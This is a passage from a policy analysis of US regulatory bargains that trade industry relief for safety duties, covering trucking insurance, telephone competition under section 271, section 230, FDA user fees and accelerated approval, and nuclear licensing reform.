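The minimum has therefore lost about two-thirds of its value against general prices and four-fifths against medical prices, which matter more to someone with serious injuries. This is a clear case of policy drift. Congress expected the department to review and adjust the amounts but did not index them to inflation.

In 2014, FMCSA said the insurance minimum was due for re-evaluation, made a new rule a high priority and asked for public comments. It received almost 2,200, but withdrew the proposal in 2017 because it lacked data on costs and benefits. Much of the data it needed was in confidential settlements and insurers' private records. In February 2026, FMCSA told Congress that it was not working on a new rule. That April, two House Democrats introduced a bill to raise the minimum to $5 million and index it (Lockridge,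 2026, *Bill in House Would Raise Minimum Insurance for Motor Carriers*).

The low insurance minimum matters less than its age suggests, because most hauliers buy more cover than the law requires. In 2013 the American Trucking Associations looked at policies for heavy trucks from two large insurers and found that 83 per cent were for $1 million and 6.5 per cent for less. A government study estimated that under 1 per cent of crashes caused damage above the legal minimum. But those few crashes are expensive. A group of trucking companies examined 8,692 of its members' settlements and found that 42 per cent of the cost would have been uninsured if every company had carried only the minimum.

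Victims of the worst crashes therefore have reason to sue someone richer than the haulier. A 1994 law stopped states from regulating trucking prices, routes and services but preserved their safety authority over motor vehicles. Freight brokers, who hire hauliers on behalf of customers, argued that the law also shielded them from lawsuits over unsafe hauliers. The Supreme Court settled the question against them in May 2026, 32 years after the law passed. In July a Texas jury returned a $604 million verdict over a fatal 2021 crash and assigned the largest share of responsibility to the broker C.H. Robinson, which plans to appeal (Lockridge, 2026, *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling*).

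### Making telephone companies comply first

Truckers got easier entry before they had to carry full insurance. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress reversed that order for local telephone companies, which had to help competitors before they got relief. Because this duty concerned competition, the case offers little evidence about safety, but it is one of the clearest American examples of conditional relief.

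The companies were the regional "Bells", created when an antitrust settlement broke up AT&T in 1984. They had near-monopolies on local calls, and the settlement barred them from selling long-distance service. Long-distance companies needed the Bells' local lines to reach customers, and a Bell that competed with them could have given them worse connections or charged them too much.

Section 271 of the 1996 act let each Bell company apply, state by state, to sell long-distance service to its local customers. The company first had to meet a 14-point checklist designed to let rivals compete for local service.

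| What the Bell had to provide | Why a rival needed it |
|---|---|
| Connections between networks, and payment for completing each other's calls | Its customers could call the Bell's customers |
| Access to the Bell's network elements, including local lines, switches, transmission links and databases | It could start without building a whole network |
| Access to poles, ducts and rights of way | It could run its own cables |
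| Emergency calls, directory and operator services, directory listings and telephone numbers | It could offer a complete service |
| Number portability and equal dialling | Customers could switch without changing numbers or dialling extra digits |
| The Bell's retail services at wholesale prices | It could resell them |

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had 90 days to decide on each application. It had to consult the state's regulator, give substantial weight to the Justice Department's assessment, and find that approval was in the public interest. The Bell also had to run its long-distance business through a separate affiliate. The act set no deadline after which a Bell that failed the checklist would be let in automatically.

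The FCC rejected five applications before it approved Bell Atlantic's in New York in December 1999, almost four years after the act. New York's regulator had hired the accounting firm KPMG to pose as a competitor and place test orders through Bell Atlantic's systems. Bell Atlantic also accepted a plan under which poor service to competitors could cost it up to $269 million a year. Within months of approval, Bell Atlantic's systems were losing competitors' orders, and the company agreed to pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. The FCC granted the last approval, for Qwest in Arizona, in December 2003.

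Rivals' share of the country's local lines rose from about 4 per cent at the end of 1999 to over 18 per cent five years later, according to the FCC. In New York, they went from 1.2 million lines to 2.8 million in the year after approval, reaching about a fifth of the market. New York was an attractive market anyway, so section 271 does not explain all of the growth there. Still, the Bells spent heavily on systems that helped their competitors, and they would have had little reason to do so if they could already sell long-distance service.

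### How the telephone bargain wore down

Once a Bell had approval, the FCC had much less leverage. It could fine the company or revoke its approval if the company stopped meeting the checklist, but revoking it would have cut off millions of long-distance customers, and the FCC never did so. The separate-affiliate rule expired three years after each approval unless the FCC extended it, while the right to sell long-distance service had no expiry date.

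The Bells also fought in court over which parts of their networks they had to lease and at what price. In 1999 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to set pricing rules but rejected its list of what the Bells had to lease. The FCC revised the list, and in 2004 a federal appeals court threw out much of the new version. The FCC then phased out rivals' right to lease local switching for ordinary customers at low regulated prices. The checklist still included switching, but without the same price rule, so leasing it was much less useful to a small competitor.

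Mergers removed the biggest competitors. AT&T stopped seeking new residential customers in 2004, and SBC, one of the Bells, bought it the following year. Verizon, the renamed Bell Atlantic, bought MCI in early 2006. By the end of that year, mergers had reduced the seven original Bells to three.

The Bells argued that cheap leasing discouraged everyone from building new networks, and that cable and mobile companies were better competition. The rivals replied that they needed leased lines to win enough customers to justify building their own. Cable and mobile did become serious competitors, which partly supports the Bells. But even if the Bells were right, the checklist secured far more compliance before approval than the later rules did afterwards.

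### Indecency rules and section 230

The 1996 act also contained a very different package on internet content. Part of it, the Communications Decency Act, made knowingly sending "indecent" material online to a child a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. It similarly banned displaying "patently offensive" material where children could see it. Another provision, section 230, protected online services from most lawsuits over what their users posted.

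It isn't clear that anyone traded the indecency rules for section 230. The Senate had backed the rules by 84 votes to 16. Representatives Cox and Wyden offered section 230 in the House as a different way to protect children, and it passed by 420 to 4. Negotiators then put both in the final act. Section 230's sponsors had not wanted the indecency rules, although the act looked like a bargain because it paired a duty on online services with relief from lawsuits.

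In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules because they restricted too much lawful speech between adults, but it left the ban on obscene material in place. Section 230 survived because nobody had challenged it. Several companies that benefited from section 230, including America Online and Microsoft, had joined the challenge to the indecency rules. Congress passed a narrower law in 1998 to keep material harmful to children off commercial websites, and the courts blocked that too.

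Supporters of section 230 regard the law as a safety measure itself. In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service that ignored users' posts might have been safer from lawsuits than one that tried to remove harmful material. Section 230 removed that disincentive to moderate and separately protected services that took down objectionable content in good faith.

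Critics reply that section 230 also protects services that do nothing about harmful posts. In *Zeran v. America Online*, decided five months after *Reno*, someone had put the plaintiff's phone number in fake advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and he received death threats. He had told the company about the posts, but an appeals court held that section 230 barred his claim. Defenders answer that if a complaint could create liability, services would delete lawful posts whenever anyone objected.

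Section 230 made voluntary moderation less risky, but it also weakened the pressure that lawsuits would have put on careless companies. Although this relief from liability had a safety purpose, it did not require services to screen anything, so on its own it could not replace a duty that the Court had struck down.

### Tying the two halves together

When a court strikes down part of a law, it normally tries to save the rest. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), a case about airline deregulation. Congress had given airline workers who lost their jobs a right to be hired first by other airlines, but had given itself an unconstitutional veto over the regulations implementing that right. The airlines wanted the hiring duty thrown out. The Court kept it because Congress would probably have wanted it even without the veto.

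This approach preserved the duty there, but it can also leave relief in force after a duty is gone. The same can happen with conditional relief if a court removes the condition. SBC challenged section 271 as an unconstitutional punishment of named companies, and in December 1997 a federal judge in Texas agreed. If that ruling had stood, the Bells could have entered the long-distance market without passing the checklist, because the act had already replaced the old antitrust ban. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1998.

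Congress can prevent this with an inseverability clause, which voids one provision if a court strikes down another. In 1996 it could have provided that section 230 would stop applying to new posts if a court struck down the indecency rules. America Online would then have had to decide whether defeating those rules was worth losing its protection from lawsuits. In the earlier example with three blocs, industry did best when it kept the relief without the duty. The clause would rule out that outcome, because a successful challenge to the duty would also end the relief.

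The clause would not have deterred the American Civil Liberties Union, which brought *Reno* to protect speech. It could even encourage opponents of the relief to sue, since a successful challenge to the duty would also end the relief. Drafters would also have to decide whether the duty should fall if a court strikes down the relief. Those who mainly want safety would prefer that the duty survive, but industry may reject such a clause.

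They would also need to say what counts as losing the duty. A court might suspend it during an appeal, or narrow it until it has little effect. Ending the relief immediately could be unfair to companies that had relied on it, so the clause might give Congress a year to pass a replacement. Some relief is hard to reverse. If Congress had tied airline deregulation to a safety duty in this way and a court had struck down the duty in 1990, no agency could have resumed control of fares, because the Civil Aeronautics Board had closed at the end of 1984.

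## Faster drug approval in return for fees and later evidence

A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA accepts that it is safe and effective. In the early 1990s the agency took an average of about two and a half years to decide. The wait kept drugs from sick people and used up part of the maker's patent term, so AIDS activists and drug companies pressed for quicker decisions.

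In 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and promised to decide on applications by set deadlines. The same year, the FDA also issued a rule on "accelerated approval", which let a company sell a drug for a serious illness on early evidence if it ran a further trial afterwards.

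Accelerated approval clearly fits the earlier definition of a bargain, because the company gets early sales and owes a trial. User fees fit less well, because a fee is not a safety duty, although it pays the people who check safety. But the fee law expires every five years, and Congress has used several renewals to add safety duties. The drug industry has had to return to Congress six times since 1992, whereas truckers got easier entry permanently.

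### How the fees and deadlines work

A company applying for drug approval in fiscal 2025 paid $4.3 million if the application needed clinical data, and there was also an annual fee of just over $400,000, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The FDA aims to decide within six months of the application on "priority" drugs, which are expected to improve significantly on existing treatments. For other new drugs the target was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. The FDA promises to meet these targets for 90 per cent of applications.

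The FDA can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, and the legal standard for approval did not change. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out that no law requires the agency to decide on time. The FDA and the industry agree on the deadlines and fees. Congress must then pass a law to renew the programme, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains.

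The pressure to meet the deadlines is financial. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay et al., 2012) argues that the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff if it kept missing its goals. The agency's drug-review centre had grown from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Companies wanted to be sure that their fees would pay for extra reviewers, so the law requires fees to add to the money Congress provides, not replace it.

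Reviews got much faster. KFF reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) gives current medians of 12 months for standard drugs and 8 months for priority drugs. The Chamber, a business lobby, also says that 70 per cent of new medicines once reached patients abroad first, whereas about 70 per cent are now approved first in the United States.

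In *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*, Olson credits the fee programme with a 50 per cent increase in review speed. The programme brought in extra staff and deadlines at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues' 2012 study gives the best evidence that the deadlines themselves mattered. It covered 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, and estimated the chance of approval in each month for drugs still under review, allowing for staff numbers. For priority drugs after 1992, this chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992 there was no peak at six months. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month, then shifted to the tenth when the deadline was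 moved to that month.

Once the FDA misses the deadline for a drug, that drug can no longer count towards the 90 per cent goal, so the agency has less reason to hurry. The question is whether rushing to meet the deadline leads it to approve more unsafe drugs.

In an earlier study, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Of the near-deadline drugs, 14 per cent were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

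FDA economists found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA's records had missed many too. The corrected rates of safety problems were 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 per cent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. That is about 13 and 11 drugs. At the lower rate, about four of the near-deadline drugs would have had safety problems, so the result depends on roughly nine extra drugs over 13 years.

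The 2012 study repeated the analysis with 337 drugs and more controls, including the disease, the drug's priority status and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. These drugs were also somewhat more likely to have a dosage form discontinued, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

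The FDA's economists disagreed again. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data still contained clear errors and that the analysis had left out obvious confounding factors. When they corrected both, the link with safety was neither robust nor statistically significant.

The FDA may approve straightforward drugs early and take longer over worrying ones, so drugs approved near the deadline could have more problems even if no one rushed. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the most worrying drugs should then miss the deadline and fall into the comparison group. But withdrawals are so rare that reclassifying a few drugs can change the result, which is also why Schick and colleagues' finding does not show that the deadlines are harmless. There is strong evidence that the FDA bunches its approvals, but only suggestive evidence that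 bunching hurts patients.

Carpenter and colleagues thought the damage might occur at the very end of a review, when FDA staff settle the label and plan how to manage known risks. In a 2002 survey of FDA reviewers, 18 per cent said they had felt pushed to approve a drug despite their own doubts. Carpenter and his 2008 co-authors favoured "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times, because they believed extra staff could make reviews just as fast with less risk.

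However, removing the deadlines might not end the rush. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021) found that drug agencies around the world also bunch their approvals at the ends of months and years, even though no specific policy sets a deadline then. It put the implied loss at $1.2 billion to $8 billion a year. It also suggested holding back some drugs from busy periods for a second look before final approval.

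### Whether the extra speed was worth it

Even if reviewers don't rush to meet deadlines, a shorter review could still miss more side effects. Mary Olson, an economist at Tulane University, tested this on 310 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2001. Within two years of approval, patients and doctors had reported 96,751 serious reactions to these drugs, including 17,797 deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. After accounting for how widely each drug was used and how novel it was, Olson found that a review 10 months shorter was associated with 12 per cent more serious reactions and 11 per cent more deaths.

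The average review time in Olson's sample fell from 31 months for drugs approved in 1990–92 to under 17 months for those approved in 1996–2001. If her estimate applies to the whole fall, serious reactions per drug would have risen by about 17 per cent. Part of the increase may come from Americans now often being the first to take a new drug. When most medicines reached other countries first, the FDA could learn from what happened to patients there.

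Olson also found that the fees themselves had little association with adverse reactions once she controlled for review speed. This is some evidence against the concern that the FDA goes easy on companies because their fees help pay its reviewers, at least for the programme's first decade.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the first two fee laws made drug companies $7 billion to $11 billion better off and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion better off. They converted the combined gain into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years saved, where a life-year is one extra year of life for one person. By comparison, they estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. To get this upper limit, they assumed that the fee laws were to blame for every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs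 had helped nobody.

This calculation estimates benefits indirectly, from drug sales and the dates of approvals and withdrawals, as NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* explains. It also lumps all types of drug together. Sales are an unreliable measure of health benefits because patients buy drugs on a doctor's advice and often with an insurer's money.

The supposed maximum for harm may also be far too low, because it relied on reactions reported to the FDA, and most reactions go unreported. The most important case is Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck sold from 1999 until it withdrew it in 2004 because of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, and that 44 per cent of such cases are fatal. If each person who died lost about 16 years of life,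 even the lower number implies more than 600,000 life-years lost, over ten times the supposed maximum for all the withdrawn drugs together.

An FDA official dismissed Graham's numbers as the product of a model. The fee law's role is also unclear. The warning signs came mainly from a large trial whose results came out after the FDA approved the drug, so a slower review of the original data might have led to the same decision.

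Olson and Philipson could both be right, because faster approval can increase side effects and still produce a large overall gain. Suppose a drug adds 1,000 life-years for every month it is on sale, and its side effects take away 100. Approving it 10 months sooner adds 9,000 life-years. If the quicker review increases the loss from side effects by 12 per cent, or 12 life-years a month, the extra harm would take more than 60 years to cancel the gain. But if a drug's benefits only just make up for its side effects, patients gain nothing from getting it early, and the extra harm leaves them worse off.

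Carpenter's finding is compatible with both. Patients could gain from faster reviews on average even if reviewers make worse decisions in the final weeks before a deadline than during the rest of the review. In that case, Congress could make the deadlines less strict and keep most of the benefit.

### Vioxx and the 2007 renewal

The Vioxx case exposed a gap in the FDA's powers. The trial that raised concern about the drug's heart risks appeared in 2000, but the FDA and Merck did not agree on new label wording about them until April 2002. The FDA could threaten to take a drug off the market, a drastic step when many patients rely on it, but it could not order a label change. For most drugs already on sale, it could only ask the company for further studies.

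Senators Grassley and Dodd introduced a drug-safety bill in 2005, but it did not pass. When the user fees were about to expire in 2007, Congress put new safety powers into the law that renewed them. The House passed it by 405 votes to 7, and President Bush signed it three days before the deadline.

The FDA could now order a company to study a serious risk after approval or change a drug's label. It could also require a risk plan (a "risk evaluation and mitigation strategy"). Some plans only require the company to give patients a leaflet. Stricter ones allow only specially trained doctors to prescribe a drug, or only patients on a central register to receive it. A company that broke the new rules faced civil penalties of up to $10 million in a single case. Vioxx had brought in about $2.5 billion a year, so the fine alone was a weak deterrent for the maker of a best-selling drug.

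The failure of the 2005 bill suggests that the renewal made a difference. The scandal created public demand for a safety law, but for three years that demand was not enough to pass one. Because of the expiry date, Congress had a bill that the industry and the FDA both badly wanted.

*Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), from the biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, lists all the renewals. The table adds one important change from the time of each renewal.

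| Year | Law renewing the fees | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | FDA Modernization Act | Standard deadline shortened from 12 to 10 months |
| 2002 | Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act | FDA could spend some of the fees on monitoring drugs after approval |
| 2007 | FDA Amendments Act | Power to order studies, label changes and risk plans |
| 2012 | FDA Safety and Innovation Act | Makers of critical drugs had to give warning of shortages |
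| 2017 | FDA Reauthorization Act | Makers of some adult cancer drugs had to study them in children |
| 2022 | FDA User Fee Reauthorization Act | Few policy changes; new powers over late trials followed in a separate law |

Renewals can also add regulatory relief, because the expiry date forces Congress to act but either side can gain from the new law. The 1997 law made it easier to win approval with one main trial instead of two, and the 2012 law created an extra fast track for "breakthrough" drugs.

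### Selling first and proving the benefit later

Accelerated approval puts the safety side in a weaker position, because each company gets its approval before it has provided all the evidence required in return. Normally a company has to show that a drug helps patients, for example by letting them live longer. Under accelerated approval it can rely on a surrogate, a measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict such a benefit, such as tumour shrinkage for a cancer drug. The company and the FDA agree on a timetable for a confirmatory trial, which usually runs while the drug is on sale.

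A company that is already selling a drug has little to gain from a trial that might end its sales. Trials can also run late through no fault of the company, for example when patients are unwilling to join a study that could give them a placebo because their doctor can prescribe the drug.

By the end of 2021, the FDA's drug centre had granted 278 accelerated approvals, according to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). Companies had finished the confirmatory trials for 139 of them, taking 48 months on average, according to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*. Another 35 approvals had been withdrawn, and 104 still had unfinished trials.

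Of those 104, 35 had a trial past its original completion date, four of them by 5 to nearly 12 years. The 35 were a third of the unfinished cases but only one in eight of all accelerated approvals. However, the count leaves out trials that finished late. A quarter of the approvals were also from 2020 and 2021, so many of those companies had had little time to miss a deadline.

Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some of those drugs may work well, but the insurers paid for them without knowing whether they did.

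A completed trial does not always show that the drug helps. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013–17 for more than five years each. Later trials showed a clinical benefit in 20 cases (43 per cent) and no improvement in survival or quality of life in 19. The other 7 had no results yet.

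Even so, the FDA gave regular approval in 29 of the cases, or 63 per cent, according to a summary by the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024). In at least nine of these, therefore, no trial had shown that patients lived longer or better. Of a larger group of 48 conversions to regular approval, 60 per cent relied on surrogate measures. A company can thus meet its obligation with a second trial that leaves open whether the drug helps patients live longer or better.

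There are reasons to accept a second surrogate measure, such as tumour growth, as the later evidence. Survival can take many years to measure, and patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which hides some of its benefit. Keeping tumours from growing may also matter to patients in itself. But under the original deal, companies could sell a drug early in return for later proving its benefit, and a second surrogate often provides only more evidence of the same kind as the first.

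Enforcement had improved in one respect. The time the FDA and companies took to withdraw cancer drugs that showed no benefit had fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). Over the same period, the time to regular approval, for drugs that won it, rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

Withdrawal could still take years if a company resisted. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A confirmatory trial published in 2019 found no benefit, and the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020. The maker asked for a hearing, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

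### The reforms after Aduhelm

The approval of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, pushed Congress to act. The FDA approved it in June 2021 because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, although an advisory committee had voted against approval, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. The agency gave Biogen about nine years to complete a confirmatory trial. Biogen expected to finish by October 2026 but abandoned both the drug and the trial in early 2024.

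The fees were due to expire in September 2022, which looked like another chance to attach reforms to their renewal. In June the House passed a renewal bill that included stronger powers over confirmatory trials. But the Senate could not agree on the policy changes, and in September Congress renewed the fees with few other provisions. MedPath noted the missing oversight measures in its coverage of the inspector general's report that month. The reforms became law only in December, as part of a large government spending bill.

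The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. Companies must report progress every six months, and the law sets out a clearer procedure for withdrawing a drug, according to HCPLive. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency could withdraw drugs more quickly as a result (Medical Xpress, 2024).

Requiring a trial to start before approval makes accelerated approval more like the telephone bargain, in which companies had to open their networks before they could enter the long-distance market. It also helps with enrolment, the hardest stage of a late trial, because patients have more reason to join while they can't get the drug elsewhere. But the law leaves the decision to the FDA, which can still approve a drug before its trial begins. In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the agency said that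 a trial should have begun enrolling patients, among other criteria, to count as "under way".

In a study of confirmatory trials, Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome wrote that drug makers "face few consequences for delays" and that it would be important to watch whether the FDA's new powers reduced those delays. RAPS reported that the three researchers left open whether the agency would need further authority. Completed trials had taken four years on average, so at that pace the first drugs approved under the new law would not have results until about 2027. Progress reports could show sooner whether trials are starting earlier, but not whether the drugs work.

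In 2025, the HHS inspector general returned to accelerated approval and reviewed how the FDA had made its decisions on 24 drugs. It had concerns about three, all of which the FDA had approved despite objections from its own reviewers or advisory committees. For two of them, the FDA had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. This is risky because a company that tries enough analyses will probably find a favourable one by chance. Two of the three drugs are now off the market, and the confirmatory trial for the third is late.

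The 2022 reforms set up a council of senior FDA officials to oversee accelerated approval. The inspector general recommended that the agency define when this council must advise on an application. Better follow-up can't fully make up for a poor approval decision, since patients may take an ineffective drug for years before the trial ends.

### How renewal changes the bargaining

In the earlier example with three blocs, the safety bloc lost its leverage once the relief became law. Relief that expires restores some of that leverage, because the industry needs the safety bloc's vote to renew it.

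Suppose each five-year renewal gives the industry a gain of 3 if the duty works and 5 if it fails. If the industry undermines the duty, it gets 5 now but nothing in the next period if the safety bloc refuses to renew the deal. If it lets the duty work, it gets 3 now and at least 3 after the renewal, or at least 6 in total. The industry therefore gains more by cooperating, as long as it believes that the safety bloc would refuse to renew a deal whose duty had failed.

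That threat is not very believable with user fees, because if they lapsed the FDA would lose many of the scientists who check whether drugs are safe. Fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008. By fiscal 2014 they covered more than 60 per cent of the drug centre's review spending, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014). In 2022 the FDA's commissioner warned staff that layoff notices might go out if Congress missed the deadline to renew the fees.

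In the example, the safety bloc loses 2 if it renews the relief and the duty fails. If losing the FDA's reviewers would mean a loss of 3, the bloc would renew anyway, and the industry would know this. Companies also want to avoid a lapse, because it would delay their own drugs. But when everyone fears a lapse, whoever is most willing to risk it has the advantage, and people who want a strong FDA cannot easily take that risk.

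This may help explain why 2007 and 2022 went differently. In 2007 the safety provisions were in the bill that Congress had to pass. In 2022 negotiators removed them when time ran short, because both sides preferred a renewal without them to no renewal. Supporters then needed a second must-pass bill, and were lucky that one came three months later.

The industry also has an advantage in drafting. Its representatives negotiate the fees and goals with the FDA before Congress sees them, while patient and consumer groups meet the agency separately. At one of those separate meetings during the latest round, the groups asked whether the FDA would publish its recommended changes to the law as well as the agreement on goals. The FDA's minutes record only that it would consider the request. Without the text, outsiders have less time to propose changes of their own or notice harmful ones.

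Other designs could keep the expiry date with less risk to the regulator. Congress could fund safety monitoring permanently and let only the promised review deadlines expire. It could also suspend the deadlines after a missed renewal but continue the fees for another year. The industry would then lose the deadlines it values, and the FDA could keep its staff. Companies would probably object to paying fees while the deadlines were suspended.

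### The renewal due in 2027

The current fee law expires on 30 September 2027, and the FDA will need new legislation to keep collecting fees after that, according to its *PDUFA VIII*. The agency held its first public meeting on the renewal in July 2025. By mid-May 2026 it had finished technical talks with the industry, according to minutes described in American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII*.

The FDA published the proposed agreement for 2028–32 on 14 August 2026 and took public comments until 16 October. Hobbs (2026) observed in *Watchdog Wednesday* that it was the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before and to involve less hiring.

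Two of the proposals relate to the problems that Carpenter and colleagues described. The FDA could extend a deadline once at its own discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). If reviewers use that option when they still have doubts about a drug, fewer of them will have to choose between rushing a decision and missing the deadline. The agency would also send companies its comments on the label one to two months before the deadline, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce noted, which would leave less to settle in the final days.

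The Chamber supports the agreement mainly because it hopes the FDA will reject fewer drugs that it later approves. Many of those rejections concern problems at factories, so the agreement adds a meeting about the factory three to six months before a company applies and another after an inspection. An outside assessor would study how often the FDA approves drugs on the first attempt, and why.

The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and the new Congress will probably write the user fee renewal. An FDA official did not expect the election to affect it much, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. Hobbs thought drug companies would face more hearings and new bills on prices, but also a Congress more willing to defend the FDA's normal procedures. The companies need that Congress to pass the renewal by the end of September, so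 its members can ask for new safety duties in return.

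## Easier licensing for nuclear power and data centres

A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor in the United States needs permission from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over this role from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. The older agency had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress thought the two jobs conflicted, so it separated them, and the promotional work later passed to the Department of Energy.

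For decades, a reactor needed two approvals. The company first applied for a construction permit, often with an unfinished design, and the NRC reviewed the plan and held a public hearing. When the plant was nearly complete, the company needed an operating licence, which meant a second safety review and possibly another hearing. The company could therefore spend billions before knowing whether it could run the plant. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion, but after state and local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning, its owner agreed in 1989 to close it without ever having run it commercially.

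### What the licensing reforms traded

In 1989 the NRC created a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. Opponents challenged it in court, and Congress wrote it into law in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. Under a combined licence, the company settles questions about the design and site before it builds. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, and the company can't load fuel until the NRC confirms the results. Opponents get another hearing only if they can show that the plant has failed or will fail one of these tests, and that this would endanger the public.

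Companies got more certainty but had to finish more of the design in advance. Opponents lost most of their second hearing and in return got a precise list of things to check. The checks were not entirely new, because the NRC also had to find under the old process that the company had built what it promised.

The next two reforms offered much less to people worried about safety. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 limited the fees that the NRC charges existing reactors. It also required the agency to set timetables for its reviews and to write a new set of rules for advanced reactors by the end of 2027. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut fees for advanced reactors and sped up reviews of approved designs at existing nuclear sites.

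| Law | Relief | New safety duty | Final votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Policy Act (1992) | One licence in place of two; fewer late hearings | Finished plant must pass the tests listed in its licence | House 363–60; Senate voice vote |
| Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (2019) | Limits on fees; review timetables | Little beyond reports on subjects such as evacuation | House 361–10; Senate voice vote |
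| ADVANCE Act (2024) | Lower fees; faster reviews | Almost none, though the NRC could hire specialists faster | House 393–13; Senate 88–2 |

The 2019 and 2024 laws kept the existing safety standard, but that alone does not make them a bargain, so they are closer to plain deregulation. The votes also overstate support for the nuclear provisions, because the 1992 act was a huge energy bill and Congress attached the ADVANCE Act to a bill that funded fire departments.

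### Was licensing what stopped reactors?

The best test of the combined licence is the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which has the first two reactors to reach operation under one. Southern Company applied for the licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. It had planned to open the reactors in 2016 and 2017 but opened them in July 2023 and April 2024. The cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion.

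An 18-month review would have saved about 29 months, while construction problems added about seven years. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, had not finished the detailed engineering when work began. Suppliers delivered faulty or late modules, workers had to redo much of their work, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017.

Regulation contributed to some of this. In 2009 the NRC required new designs to withstand the impact of a large aircraft, so Westinghouse had to strengthen the building around the reactor. The combined licence also fixed many details, and Southern needed more than a hundred amendments during construction. If these were the main regulatory costs, a shorter review before construction would not have removed them.

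The NRC issued combined licences for 14 reactors, but only the two at Vogtle have opened. Two more, in South Carolina, had cost about $9 billion when their owners abandoned them in 2017. Construction never began on most of the rest, largely because cheap natural gas had made new reactors look like a bad investment.

This evidence covers only companies that got through licensing, and all of them chose water-cooled designs that the NRC understood. Licensing could still have been the main obstacle for unusual reactors. NuScale, which makes small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million developing its first design and getting it through the NRC. But that design's first planned project, in Idaho, was cancelled in 2023 because the expected price of its electricity had risen and too few utilities had signed up. Licensing probably mattered more for new designs than for Vogtle, but it was not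 the only constraint on either.

### The 2025 executive order

In May 2025, less than a year after the ADVANCE Act, President Trump signed *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), an executive order requiring the NRC to rewrite its regulations and guidance within 18 months. The order quoted the ADVANCE Act's instruction that regulation should be efficient and not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy, and presented the rewrite as what Congress had asked for. But Congress had not voted on most of the specific changes that followed.

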